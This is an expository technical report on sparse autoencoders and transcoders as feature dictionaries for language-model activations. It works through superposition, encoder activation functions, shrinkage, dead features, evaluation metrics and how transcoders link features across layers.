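# Sparse autoencoders and transcoders as feature bases for neural network activations

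## Activations, directions and what "basis" means here

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the activations, or internal numbers, of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the vector of activations at some point in the larger model's computation and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, also as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. Both tools belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs.

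The raw numbers inside a network are nearly unreadable. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are attractive because the directions they learn might let us describe, in a few readable terms, what a model does with a given input. People often call these directions a "basis", but the full set does not meet the mathematical definition of one. This section starts with where the vectors come from, then considers what other definition the set might meet.

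### The vectors inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes an output and adds it back to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs. A last linear map turns the final stream into a score for every possible next token.

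A typical layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. The MLP works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to get its output. The units between the two matrices are the neurons. One common nonlinear function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

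An activation is the vector of *d* numbers at one layer and one token position. It may be the residual stream, the neurons of an MLP or the MLP's output. For the residual stream, *d* ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP typically has four times that many neurons. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream carries output from a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

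The individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. In practice some coordinates do stand out, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. Neurons differ because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Rotating them would change the computation, so there is some reason to expect meaningful properties to line up with single neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such coordinates a privileged basis.

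### Why single neurons were hard to read

Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as the neurons in vision models that detect curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the vision model Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. You can't tell which of its several meanings applies just from the fact that a polysemantic neuron fired, so an explanation built from such neurons is ambiguous at every step.

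Polysemantic neurons don't necessarily mean that a network is overcrowded, although people usually infer this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. If two properties lie on perpendicular axes, one neuron each, rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both properties. The network has as much room as before and has lost no information.

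Bricken and colleagues found another cause of the same outcome. Suppose a single on-or-off neuron helps predict the next token when four equally likely, mutually exclusive properties each call for a different token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the best average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two properties, even though only one neuron is ever active and nothing overlaps.

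The examples justify looking for other directions but don't show how the mixing arose. Neurons also remain an option. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build their analysis on learned directions but say that MLP neurons can also yield useful results.

### Two hypotheses

The search for better directions rests on a hypothesis about how networks store information. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each property that the model represents, with few non-zero weights on any one input:

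$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $a_i$ is the direction for property $i$, and $z_i$ is the strength of that property on the input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. A good representation of the headline should let us recover that the text is about tennis, that it names two particular players, that the event took place in England and that the win was decisive. Almost every other property the model can represent would have strength zero.

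Only the last step, from feature strengths to the activation, has to be linear. Before that, the model may need many nonlinear steps to compute that a match was one-sided.

The literature often uses "feature" for two different things. In this report, a true feature is a property that the model itself represents or computes. A feature, without the adjective, is one learned element of a dictionary, the full set of directions that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder has learned. It may or may not match a true feature. True features are also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a true feature as any function of the input, which is too broad, and as any property humans can understand, which would exclude properties that a model had discovered but people had not. They settled loosely on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted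 that this definition is slightly circular.

The first evidence for linearity came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The architecture also gives a reason to expect linearity. Each layer starts by taking linear combinations of its input, so it can pick out a property in a single step if that property lies along a direction. Neither argument shows that *every* property is linear. Shi and colleagues distinguish the weak claim that some concepts are directions from the strong claim that all are, and note reported counterexamples to the strong claim.

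The second hypothesis, superposition, is that a network stores more true features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A *d*-dimensional space has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more properties than that, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. The drawback is interference, because each active feature also looks like a slight activation of many others. This may be acceptable if few features are active at once.

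Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either on or off, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A nonlinear readout treats the first feature as on when $h$ is positive and the second as on when $h$ is negative. It fails only when both are on and cancel, so it works well when the features are rare. If each is on independently one time in twenty, both are on for one input in 400, and the readout recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half, however rare the features are.

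Very small networks, at least, do learn such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the model represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. This clearly shows that superposition can happen, but for real language models it remains a well-motivated hypothesis, and the 2022 paper says it is very unclear how far the toy results carry over.

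*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes storing features, or linear representation (the sum above), from reading them, or linear accessibility, where a single fixed linear probe can recover each strength. Accessibility requires more dimensions: with *K* of *M* features active, a nonlinear search can recover the strengths from a number of dimensions proportional to *K* log(*M*/*K*), but linear readout of every such combination needs a number that grows nearly as the square of *K*. The paper also shows that the direction that best detects a feature can differ from the one along which the model writes it.

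### A dictionary is not a basis of the whole space

In linear algebra, a basis of a *d*-dimensional space is a set of vectors that spans the space (every vector in the space is a linear combination of them) and is independent (none of them is a linear combination of the others). A basis always has exactly *d* vectors, and it gives every vector in the space exactly one set of coefficients. If a vector had two, subtracting one combination from the other would give a combination that equals zero but has some nonzero coefficients, which independence rules out.

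A dictionary with *M* directions, where *M* is larger than *d*, may span the space but cannot be linearly independent. For example, three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so raising all three coefficients by the same amount does not change the point they describe. The coefficients (1, 0, 0), (5, 4, 4) and (0, −1, −1) all give the first arrow, and the geometry alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. If at most one coefficient may be non-zero, only (1, 0, 0) is allowed.

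The same thing happens at realistic sizes. If *d* = 4,000, *M* = 16,000 and the dictionary spans the space, the coefficients that reproduce a given activation form a family with 12,000 dimensions. Bricken and colleagues call such a set of directions an "overcomplete linear basis", and the phrase has stuck, although a basis in the usual sense would give each activation exactly one set of coefficients. They explain that recovering the coefficients means inverting a very rectangular matrix, which is possible only because the answer has to be sparse, that is, mostly zeros.

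Even then, the sparse answer may not be unique. Peng and colleagues guarantee uniqueness by requiring that no combination of up to 2*K* directions comes close to cancelling out, where *K* is the most features that any input may use. All of this assumes that the right directions are already known. In a trained network they are not, so the dictionary has to be learned from the same data as the coefficients. Whether the data allow only one dictionary is a separate question that needs its own assumptions.

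### What "low-dimensional" means

Let *K* = 50, so that each activation is close to a weighted sum of 50 of the 16,000 directions. The features with non-zero strength on an input are its active set. If their 50 directions are independent, they form a basis in the strict sense for the 50-dimensional subspace they span, and the strengths are unique given the active set. The term "basis" is therefore accurate for the active features of one input at a time.

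Different inputs usually have different active sets, and so different subspaces. The data therefore lie near a union of many 50-dimensional subspaces, which together can span all 4,000 dimensions. Principal component analysis, the standard tool for finding low-dimensional structure, looks for a single small subspace that suits all inputs, and on data like these it might find none. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) states more generally that the more low-dimensional subspaces the data occupy, the larger the dictionary that describes them.

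Because features can recombine, the 16,000 directions allow about 5 × 10^145 possible active sets of 50, though real text can reach only a tiny fraction of them. If the directions came in fixed groups of 50, there would be only 320 subspaces. The short description replaces 4,000 numbers with 50 strengths, but it also has to include which 50 features they belong to. That takes roughly 480 bits if every active set is equally likely. To understand the result, a reader also needs to know what each of those features stands for.

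Sparse autoencoders normally allow only positive strengths, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also models activations as non-negative combinations, which confines each input to a wedge of its subspace. The same paper notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated shape than a single line. A sum of 50 terms only approximates the activation, and the part it leaves out may be important.

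Actual dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons and trained others with up to 131,072. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features across the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, and report on the order of a hundred active features per token position. But a whole prompt has many positions, and a map of how its active features affect one another can have millions of links, so a short description of each activation does not by itself give a short description of what the model did.

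### From image patches to language models

The mathematics goes back to sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in 1996 and 1997 to describe small patches of natural images. Their method solves a new optimisation problem for every data point. A sparse autoencoder instead makes one pass through a trained network, which takes much less computation but, as *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out, can return a worse set of coefficients. Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word embeddings in 2018 and split the vector of an ambiguous word into its separate senses. According to *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025), a 2022 experiment by Lee Sharkey showed that sparse autoencoders could recover known features from artificial data. Work on trained language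 models grew quickly in 2023, with Bricken and colleagues studying a one-layer transformer and Cunningham and colleagues studying small public models. Transcoders followed in 2024.

### Describing activations and describing computation

People who say that such a dictionary can describe a model's behaviour are making two claims. The first is that the model's activation vectors lie near sparse sums of this kind, and that the learned directions match the true features. The second is that the model's layers compute with these features, so a list of the active features and their effects on one another explains how the model produced its output.

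A linear map may be able to read a property from an activation even if the model never uses that property, so finding it there is weak evidence of use. Shi and colleagues report a result by Hänni and colleagues that, in suitable random one-layer MLPs, a linear map can read off whether any given pair of input properties is present together. Nobody trained those networks to compute such pairs, and no later step uses that information.

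Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Testing the first means measuring how much of the activation a few features reproduce, and checking whether the data favor one dictionary over its rivals. Good reconstruction alone does not show that they do. Testing the second means changing a feature inside the model and checking whether later features and the output shift as predicted. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. A transcoder targets the computation directly because it is trained to imitate what a layer does, but it still needs to be tested by intervention. Ameisen and colleagues warn that their replacement for a model's MLPs may reach the same outputs by different mechanisms, and they use interventions to check.

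## How a sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a few directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions and a way to compute, for each activation, the strengths of the few directions that make it up. Its training data is a large sample of activations, with no labels for what the directions should mean. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million directions on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text.

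### One pass through the network

Each feature $i$ has an encoder direction $e_i$, which detects it, a bias $c_i$, and a decoder direction $v_i$, which it adds to the output. The dictionary as a whole has one more bias, a vector $b$ that acts as a centre for the activations. Given an activation $x$, the SAE subtracts $b$ and computes one number per feature, the pre-activation:

$$p_i = e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i.$$

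A sparsifying function $\sigma$ then sets most of these numbers to zero. What remains are the strengths $f = \sigma(p)$, and the reconstruction is the sum of the active decoder directions, each multiplied by its strength, with the centre added back:

$$\hat{x} = b + f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + \dots + f_M v_M.$$

Some published dictionaries appear to skip the subtraction. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) subtract $b$ during training and then replace each $c_i$ with $c_i - e_i \cdot b$, which gives the same pre-activations without the subtraction. *Gemma Scope 2* describes a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the collection on 19 December.

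Training adjusts all the directions and biases to make a loss small. In the original form, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_M).$$

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the strengths (their sum, since none is negative) times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Without the second term, the SAE could reconstruct activations perfectly without separating anything in them. For example, if it had two features per dimension, one feature could copy the positive part of each coordinate and the other could copy the negative part.

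### A dictionary of three directions

A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Let the dictionary be $v_1 = (1, 0)$, $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, each of length 1, with all biases zero, and let the activation be $x = (1.2, 1.6)$. The strengths $(1.2, 1.6, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$ both reproduce $x$ exactly, the second because $x = 2v_3$. All strengths of the form $(1.2 - 0.6t,\ 1.6 - 0.8t,\ t)$ are also exact, so reconstruction error alone can't determine which to use.

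The L1 norm of the code is $2.8 - 0.4t$, which falls from 2.8 for the two-term code ($t = 0$) to 2 for the single-term code ($t = 2$), so an L1 penalty selects the single-term code. Counting active features also favors that code, because it uses one feature, while the two-term code uses two and the codes in between use all three. But the penalty would select $v_3$ even if the model had produced this activation by adding 1.2 of $v_1$ to 1.6 of $v_2$. Sparsity is therefore an assumption about how the model produced the vector, and we can't confirm it from the vector alone.

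The L1 penalty also has an unwanted effect. Suppose $\lambda = 0.2$ and only the third feature is active, with strength $f$. The loss is then

$$(2 - f)^2 + 0.2f.$$

The derivative of the loss, $-2(2 - f) + 0.2$, is zero at $f = 1.9$. The loss is 0.39 there and 0.40 at the correct strength, 2, so training settles on a value that is too low. This error is called shrinkage. It lowers the strength of a feature acting alone by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if the strength was less than $\lambda/2$ to begin with.

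Gao and colleagues tested trained SAEs for shrinkage by keeping each input's active set fixed and refitting only the strengths. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the strengths rose on average, as expected if training had pushed them down. Rescaling the strengths afterwards only partly fixes the problem, because the penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns.

Training can also lower the L1 penalty without using fewer directions. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The usual fix is to hold every decoder direction at length 1.

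### Four ways to switch features off

The original SAEs use a ReLU, which leaves every feature with a positive pre-activation active. They are trained with an L1 penalty, which adds the same amount to the loss for each unit of feature strength. This combination doesn't fix the number of active features per input, so a researcher who wants a particular average has to try several values of $\lambda$.

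A ReLU works poorly when directions overlap. If each encoder direction in the example equals the matching decoder direction, the pre-activations for (1.2, 1.6) are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. A ReLU keeps all three, so the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), twice the input. A bias of −1.6 would set the second feature to zero, but on the input (0, 2), where that feature should have strength 2, the same bias would reduce it to 0.4.

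A JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$, sets pre-activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. With thresholds of 1.7, the strengths are (0, 0, 2) for the first input and (0, 2, 0) for the second, and both are exact. However, weak inputs such as (0, 1) activate nothing. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that a threshold helps because it separates deciding whether a feature is present from estimating its strength. The slightly earlier Gated SAE separates these steps with two linked encoders, and is equivalent to a JumpReLU when the encoders share their directions.

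With thresholds in place, the loss can penalise the number of active features directly:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero strengths. This avoids shrinkage, since a strong feature costs no more than a weak one. It is harder to train, because nudging a threshold usually changes nothing at all for a given input and so gives no gradient. *Jumping Ahead* gets around this by estimating the gradient of the *average* loss from inputs whose pre-activations fall very near the threshold. Raising a threshold slightly drops the feature on those inputs, which saves $\lambda$ each time and usually worsens the reconstruction. The threshold settles where the two effects balance on average. The number of active features can vary from input to input, and $\lambda$ controls its average only indirectly. For Gemma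 Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced the simple count with a squared penalty around a target number.

TopK is simpler. It keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty and the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. This assumes that every token, even a comma, contains exactly $k$ features. Gao and colleagues, who introduced the method for language models, say that a fixed number is likely suboptimal. They also found that allowing many more active features after training makes the reconstruction considerably worse, because their SAEs adapt to the $k$ used in training.

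BatchTopK lets the number of features vary between activations. It keeps the $nk$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $n$ activations, so $k$ is only an average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one such SAE used a single feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others. The inputs with very few features were mostly the marker that begins a text, where there is little to represent. After training, they switch to a fixed threshold so that an activation's code doesn't depend on the others in its batch. This threshold is the average of the smallest value kept in each batch.

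At equal sparsity, the newer functions all reconstruct activations better than the ReLU, with only small differences among them. *Jumping Ahead* found JumpReLU as good as TopK or slightly better on Gemma 2 9B. Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better than both on GPT-2 Small, but its results against JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B were mixed. All four functions assume that a feature is a single direction with a strength, though some other encoders drop this assumption.

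### One affine map for each active set

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out a property that the four functions share. Each strength is either zero or exactly the pre-activation. It follows that an SAE is very simple once the active set is known. For all inputs with the same active set $S$,

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in S} v_i \left( e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i \right) = A_S\, x + \text{constant}, \qquad A_S = \sum_{i \in S} v_i e_i^{\top}.$$

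This is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector. Each matrix $v_i e_i^{\top}$ has rank at most 1, so the rank of $A_S$ is at most the number of active features. The SAE is nonlinear only because the active set depends on the input activation.

In the small example with thresholds of 1.7, the input (1.3, 1.5) activates only the third feature, with strength 1.98. The reconstruction is about (1.19, 1.58). The map for this active set keeps the part of the input along $v_3$ and discards the part perpendicular to it.

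### The gap between the encoder and the best code

The code an SAE computes in a single pass can be worse than the best sparse code its dictionary allows. This difference is called the amortisation gap.

The three-direction dictionary shows why a gap is unavoidable. For the activations $v_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, $v_1 + v_3 = (1.6, 0.8)$ and $v_2 + v_3 = (0.6, 1.8)$, the exact code with the smallest L1 norm gives the third feature strength 1, so its pre-activation must equal 1 at all three points. The pre-activation is an affine function of the two coordinates, so it can equal 1 at these three points only if it equals 1 everywhere. But the right strength at $(1.2, 1.6)$ is 2, so no encoder direction and bias can give the right strength for all four activations.

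*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general limit on encoders made of one linear map and a simple nonlinear function. Suppose each input combines at most $K$ of $N$ true features, with $K$ at least 2, and the activation has fewer than $N$ dimensions but enough for an ideal method to recover all combinations. Such an encoder still can't recover them all, because its pre-activations vary in no more dimensions than the activation does. The theorem is about recovering every possible sparse combination. Real activations may use a narrower range of them, on which a simple encoder could do well.

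O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding with an SAE on artificial data with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. The strengths from sparse coding correlated with the true ones over 10% better than the SAE's did. They then trained dictionaries of 16,896 features on GPT-2 Small. An ordinary SAE left a normalised error of 0.061 with 36 features active on average. Giving the encoder a hidden layer reduced both numbers modestly, to 0.055 and 31. This comparison used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty rather than newer activation functions. A test by Gao and colleagues suggests that some of the gap between SAEs and sparse coding remains with TopK, since refitting the strengths of the same active features noticeably improved its reconstructions too.

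A more powerful encoder isn't obviously better for interpretability. Bricken and colleagues kept theirs simple because they worried that a more powerful one might extract features the model itself cannot use. O'Neill and colleagues reply that many layers of computation have already shaped the activation, and that their more complex encoder produced features that were easier to describe. This addresses whether the features are readable, but not whether the model uses them.

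### Features that never fire

Many of the features in a large dictionary can be useless because they never activate. If a feature's strength is zero on every input, the main loss gives no gradient for its directions, so the feature doesn't change. Researchers typically call a feature dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without activating. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died when they took no precautions, and they cite an Anthropic dictionary of 34 million features in which only 12 million were alive.

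Tang and colleagues give an example of how training can get stuck with a dead feature. Two true features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each appears alone with strength 1, and the SAE has two features of its own. The first fires for both inputs and outputs (0.5, 0.5), while the second never fires. The total squared error over the two inputs is 1, although zero is achievable. Training stays there because no small change to the working feature's weights reduces the error, and the dead feature receives no training signal.

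Dead features become much rarer if each encoder direction starts out equal to its decoder direction and an auxiliary loss trains the dead features to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. With both precautions, only 7% of Gao and colleagues' 16 million features were dead. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's public collection of TopK dictionaries for its language models, uses the same auxiliary loss and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of the dictionaries. The problem returns when very few features may be active. In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the number of dead features rose at an average of 15 active features, despite an auxiliary loss. Many of these dead features fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as live.

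Some features have the opposite fault and fire on more than 10% of tokens. These tend to be harder to interpret, and McDougall and colleagues eliminated them from Gemma Scope 2 with an extra penalty on frequent features.

### Measuring the quality of a dictionary

The simplest measure is L0, the average number of active features per token. Gemma Scope 2 offers dictionaries with L0 targets from 10 to 150 and sizes from about 16,000 to a million features. A lower L0 means a shorter description, but L0 means little without the reconstruction error, and even the two together can mislead. Gao and colleagues imagine an infinitely large dictionary with a direction for every possible activation, which would have an L0 of 1 and no error but would reveal no structure.

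Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the usual measure of error:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 0, and guessing the mean every time gives 1. Recent figures vary a lot:

- For the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) reports an FVU of 0.12 with a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of 16,384 features.
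- The same paper reports 0.35 for a dictionary of 131,072 features, 32 of them active, on an MLP's output in Llama 3.2 1B. Applying that dictionary to the residual stream gives 1.08, which is worse than guessing the mean.
- *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) gives reconstruction errors of about 14% for Gemma 3 4B and 12B, and about 34% for a late layer of Qwen3 8B with 100 active features.
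- For the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) finds an FVU below 0.1 at most layers.

These numbers come from different layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, so they can't be used to rank the dictionaries. They show that a good current dictionary commonly misses a tenth to a third of the variance, and the missing part may have structure.

An SAE can also have a low FVU without having found anything the model learned. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) trained SAEs on the small model Pythia-70m and on an untrained copy of it, and the SAEs explained about the same share of the variance in both. If the untrained model's vectors had been Gaussian noise, SAEs of that size could have explained only about 6%. The vectors evidently have plenty of regularity even without training, perhaps because the text itself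 is so regular.

FVU also weights all variance equally, although some small components of an activation may matter greatly to the output. Researchers therefore also measure how much the model's next-token loss increases when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. McDougall and colleagues found similar FVU for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but consistently larger increases in loss for the residual stream. That makes sense, since an error in the stream affects everything later layers read, and one MLP's output is only part of that.

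Many papers convert the increase into a percentage, called loss recovered. It is 100% if the loss doesn't change and 0% if the reconstruction does no better than replacing the activation with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with reconstruction} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{original loss}}.$$

The share of loss recovered makes a dictionary look better than it is, because the baseline replaces the whole residual stream with zeros, which wrecks the model. If the original loss is 2 and zeros raise it to 12, a reconstruction that raises it to 2.2 scores 98%. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports 98.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with 69 active features and only 77.6% of the variance explained. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that reconstruction inserted predicted text only as well as a model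 trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The loss is also averaged over ordinary text, so even a small increase could hide the complete failure of some rare behaviour.

These measures don't show whether a person can understand the features. Researchers mostly use automated interpretability scores for that. In the version used for Gemma Scope 2, a language model is given passages where a feature fires and passages where it doesn't, and writes a short explanation of the feature. A model is then given the explanation and a shuffled set of passages, and has to pick out the ones where the feature fires. A high score shows that a short explanation can predict when the feature fires, at least on the kind of passages tested.

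The description may still be wrong in ways the test misses. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Under an earlier scoring method, an explanation covering every use of "stop" scored well because it included all the real cases and the method rarely penalised false ones. EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* notes that a low score may reflect a poor explanation rather than an unclear feature, and proposes tests that need no written explanation.

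A more serious problem is that SAEs can score highly even on a model that has learned nothing, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports. The SAE's own training also seems to have little effect on the scores, since Shi and colleagues cite dictionaries that stay close to their random starting directions and score nearly as well as fully trained ones. McDougall and colleagues evaluate their own dictionaries by L0, FVU, the increase in loss and automated interpretability scores, but acknowledge that the field has not agreed on a reliable measure.

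## How a transcoder approximates a layer's computation

A sparse autoencoder describes one activation at a time. To explain a model's behaviour, we also need to know how the features in one activation produce the features in the next, often through an MLP with thousands of nonlinear neurons. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for that MLP, designed to make the connections between features simple.

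### Why SAE features are hard to connect through an MLP

Suppose one SAE describes an MLP's input and another describes its output. Let $v_i$ be the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the first SAE and $e_j$ the encoder direction of feature $j$ in the second. Neuron $n$ of the MLP has input weights $r_n$, output weights $w_n$ and pre-activation $z_n$, and $\varphi$ is the nonlinear function. If the strength of feature $i$ rises slightly, the pre-activation of feature $j$ changes at the rate

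$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial f_i} = \sum_n (e_j \cdot w_n)\,\varphi'(z_n)\,(r_n \cdot v_i).$$

The dot products are fixed after training, but the slopes $\varphi'(z_n)$ depend on the whole input. For a ReLU neuron, the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

For example, suppose an MLP reads a single number $x$ and has two ReLU neurons whose outputs sum to $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$. A feature that increases $x$ raises the output when $x$ is positive and lowers it when $x$ is negative, so the link is +1 on some inputs and −1 on others. SAE features in real models usually involve many neurons, so their links can take a vast number of values.

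*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that an experiment on one input might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames do the same or whether the Polish feature has that effect in other sentences. Averaging over many inputs gives a general answer but doesn't show how much the link mattered on any particular one. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses this by including these links in the training loss, so that the SAEs learn features with few strong links between them, although the links still vary with the input.

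### A sparse copy of the layer

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$f_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{y} = b + f_1 v_1 + f_2 v_2 + \dots + f_M v_M.$$

Dunefsky and colleagues use a ReLU for $\sigma$ and train with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_M).$$

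The sparsity term is the same as in the original SAE loss, but the error term compares the transcoder's output with the layer's output for the same input, rather than with the input itself. Later transcoders use JumpReLU or TopK, as SAEs do.

A transcoder's encoder directions are in the MLP's input space and its decoder directions are in the output space, so some standard SAE practices are no longer justified. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes Google's earlier collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, includes transcoders whose encoder directions are not initialized to equal their decoder directions. These transcoders also don't subtract $b$ from the input, because $b$ is the centre of the MLP's outputs.

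In the absolute-value example, an SAE trained on the output needs only one feature, with strength $|x|$. That feature describes the output perfectly, but we can't tell from it whether $x$ was positive or negative. A transcoder needs two features, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, and each has a fixed relation to $x$.

In this case the transcoder's features are the MLP's two neurons. In a real layer, many neurons are active at once, so copying them all would result in a large sparsity penalty. The transcoder has to learn a larger set of features, fewer of which are active at once, and it usually can't match the layer exactly.

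### A fixed weight between two features

The first useful property of transcoders concerns features in different layers. Let feature $i$ belong to the transcoder of an earlier layer and feature $j$ to that of a later layer. Feature $j$ reads the residual stream at its own layer. One of the outputs summed there is the earlier MLP's, which equals the transcoder's prediction plus an error. Substituting this into the pre-activation of feature $j$ gives

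$$p_j = \sum_i f_i\,(v_i \cdot e_j) + e_j \cdot (\text{everything else in the stream}) + c_j.$$

The direct contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ is therefore

$$f_i \times (v_i \cdot e_j).$$

Feature $i$'s strength depends on the input, but the dot product can be computed from the transcoders' weights alone. If the dot product is 0.5, feature $i$ contributes 1.5 when its strength is 3 and 0.5 when its strength is 1. The contribution is proportional to the strength because each MLP's nonlinearity is now part of how the features' strengths are computed, and the path from one feature to the next contains only addition.

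A feature can also affect features at later token positions through attention. An attention head multiplies information from the earlier token by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ and by an attention score $a$, which measures how strongly the later token attends to the earlier one. The contribution becomes $f_i \times a \times (e_j \cdot W_{OV} v_i)$. This formula treats the score as fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to the earlier token. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each MLP by a number that depends on the input, and Ameisen and colleagues hold that number fixed too.

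The fixed factor lets researchers study a feature without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues take the dot product of a first-layer feature's encoder direction with each vocabulary token's embedding. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it detects Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

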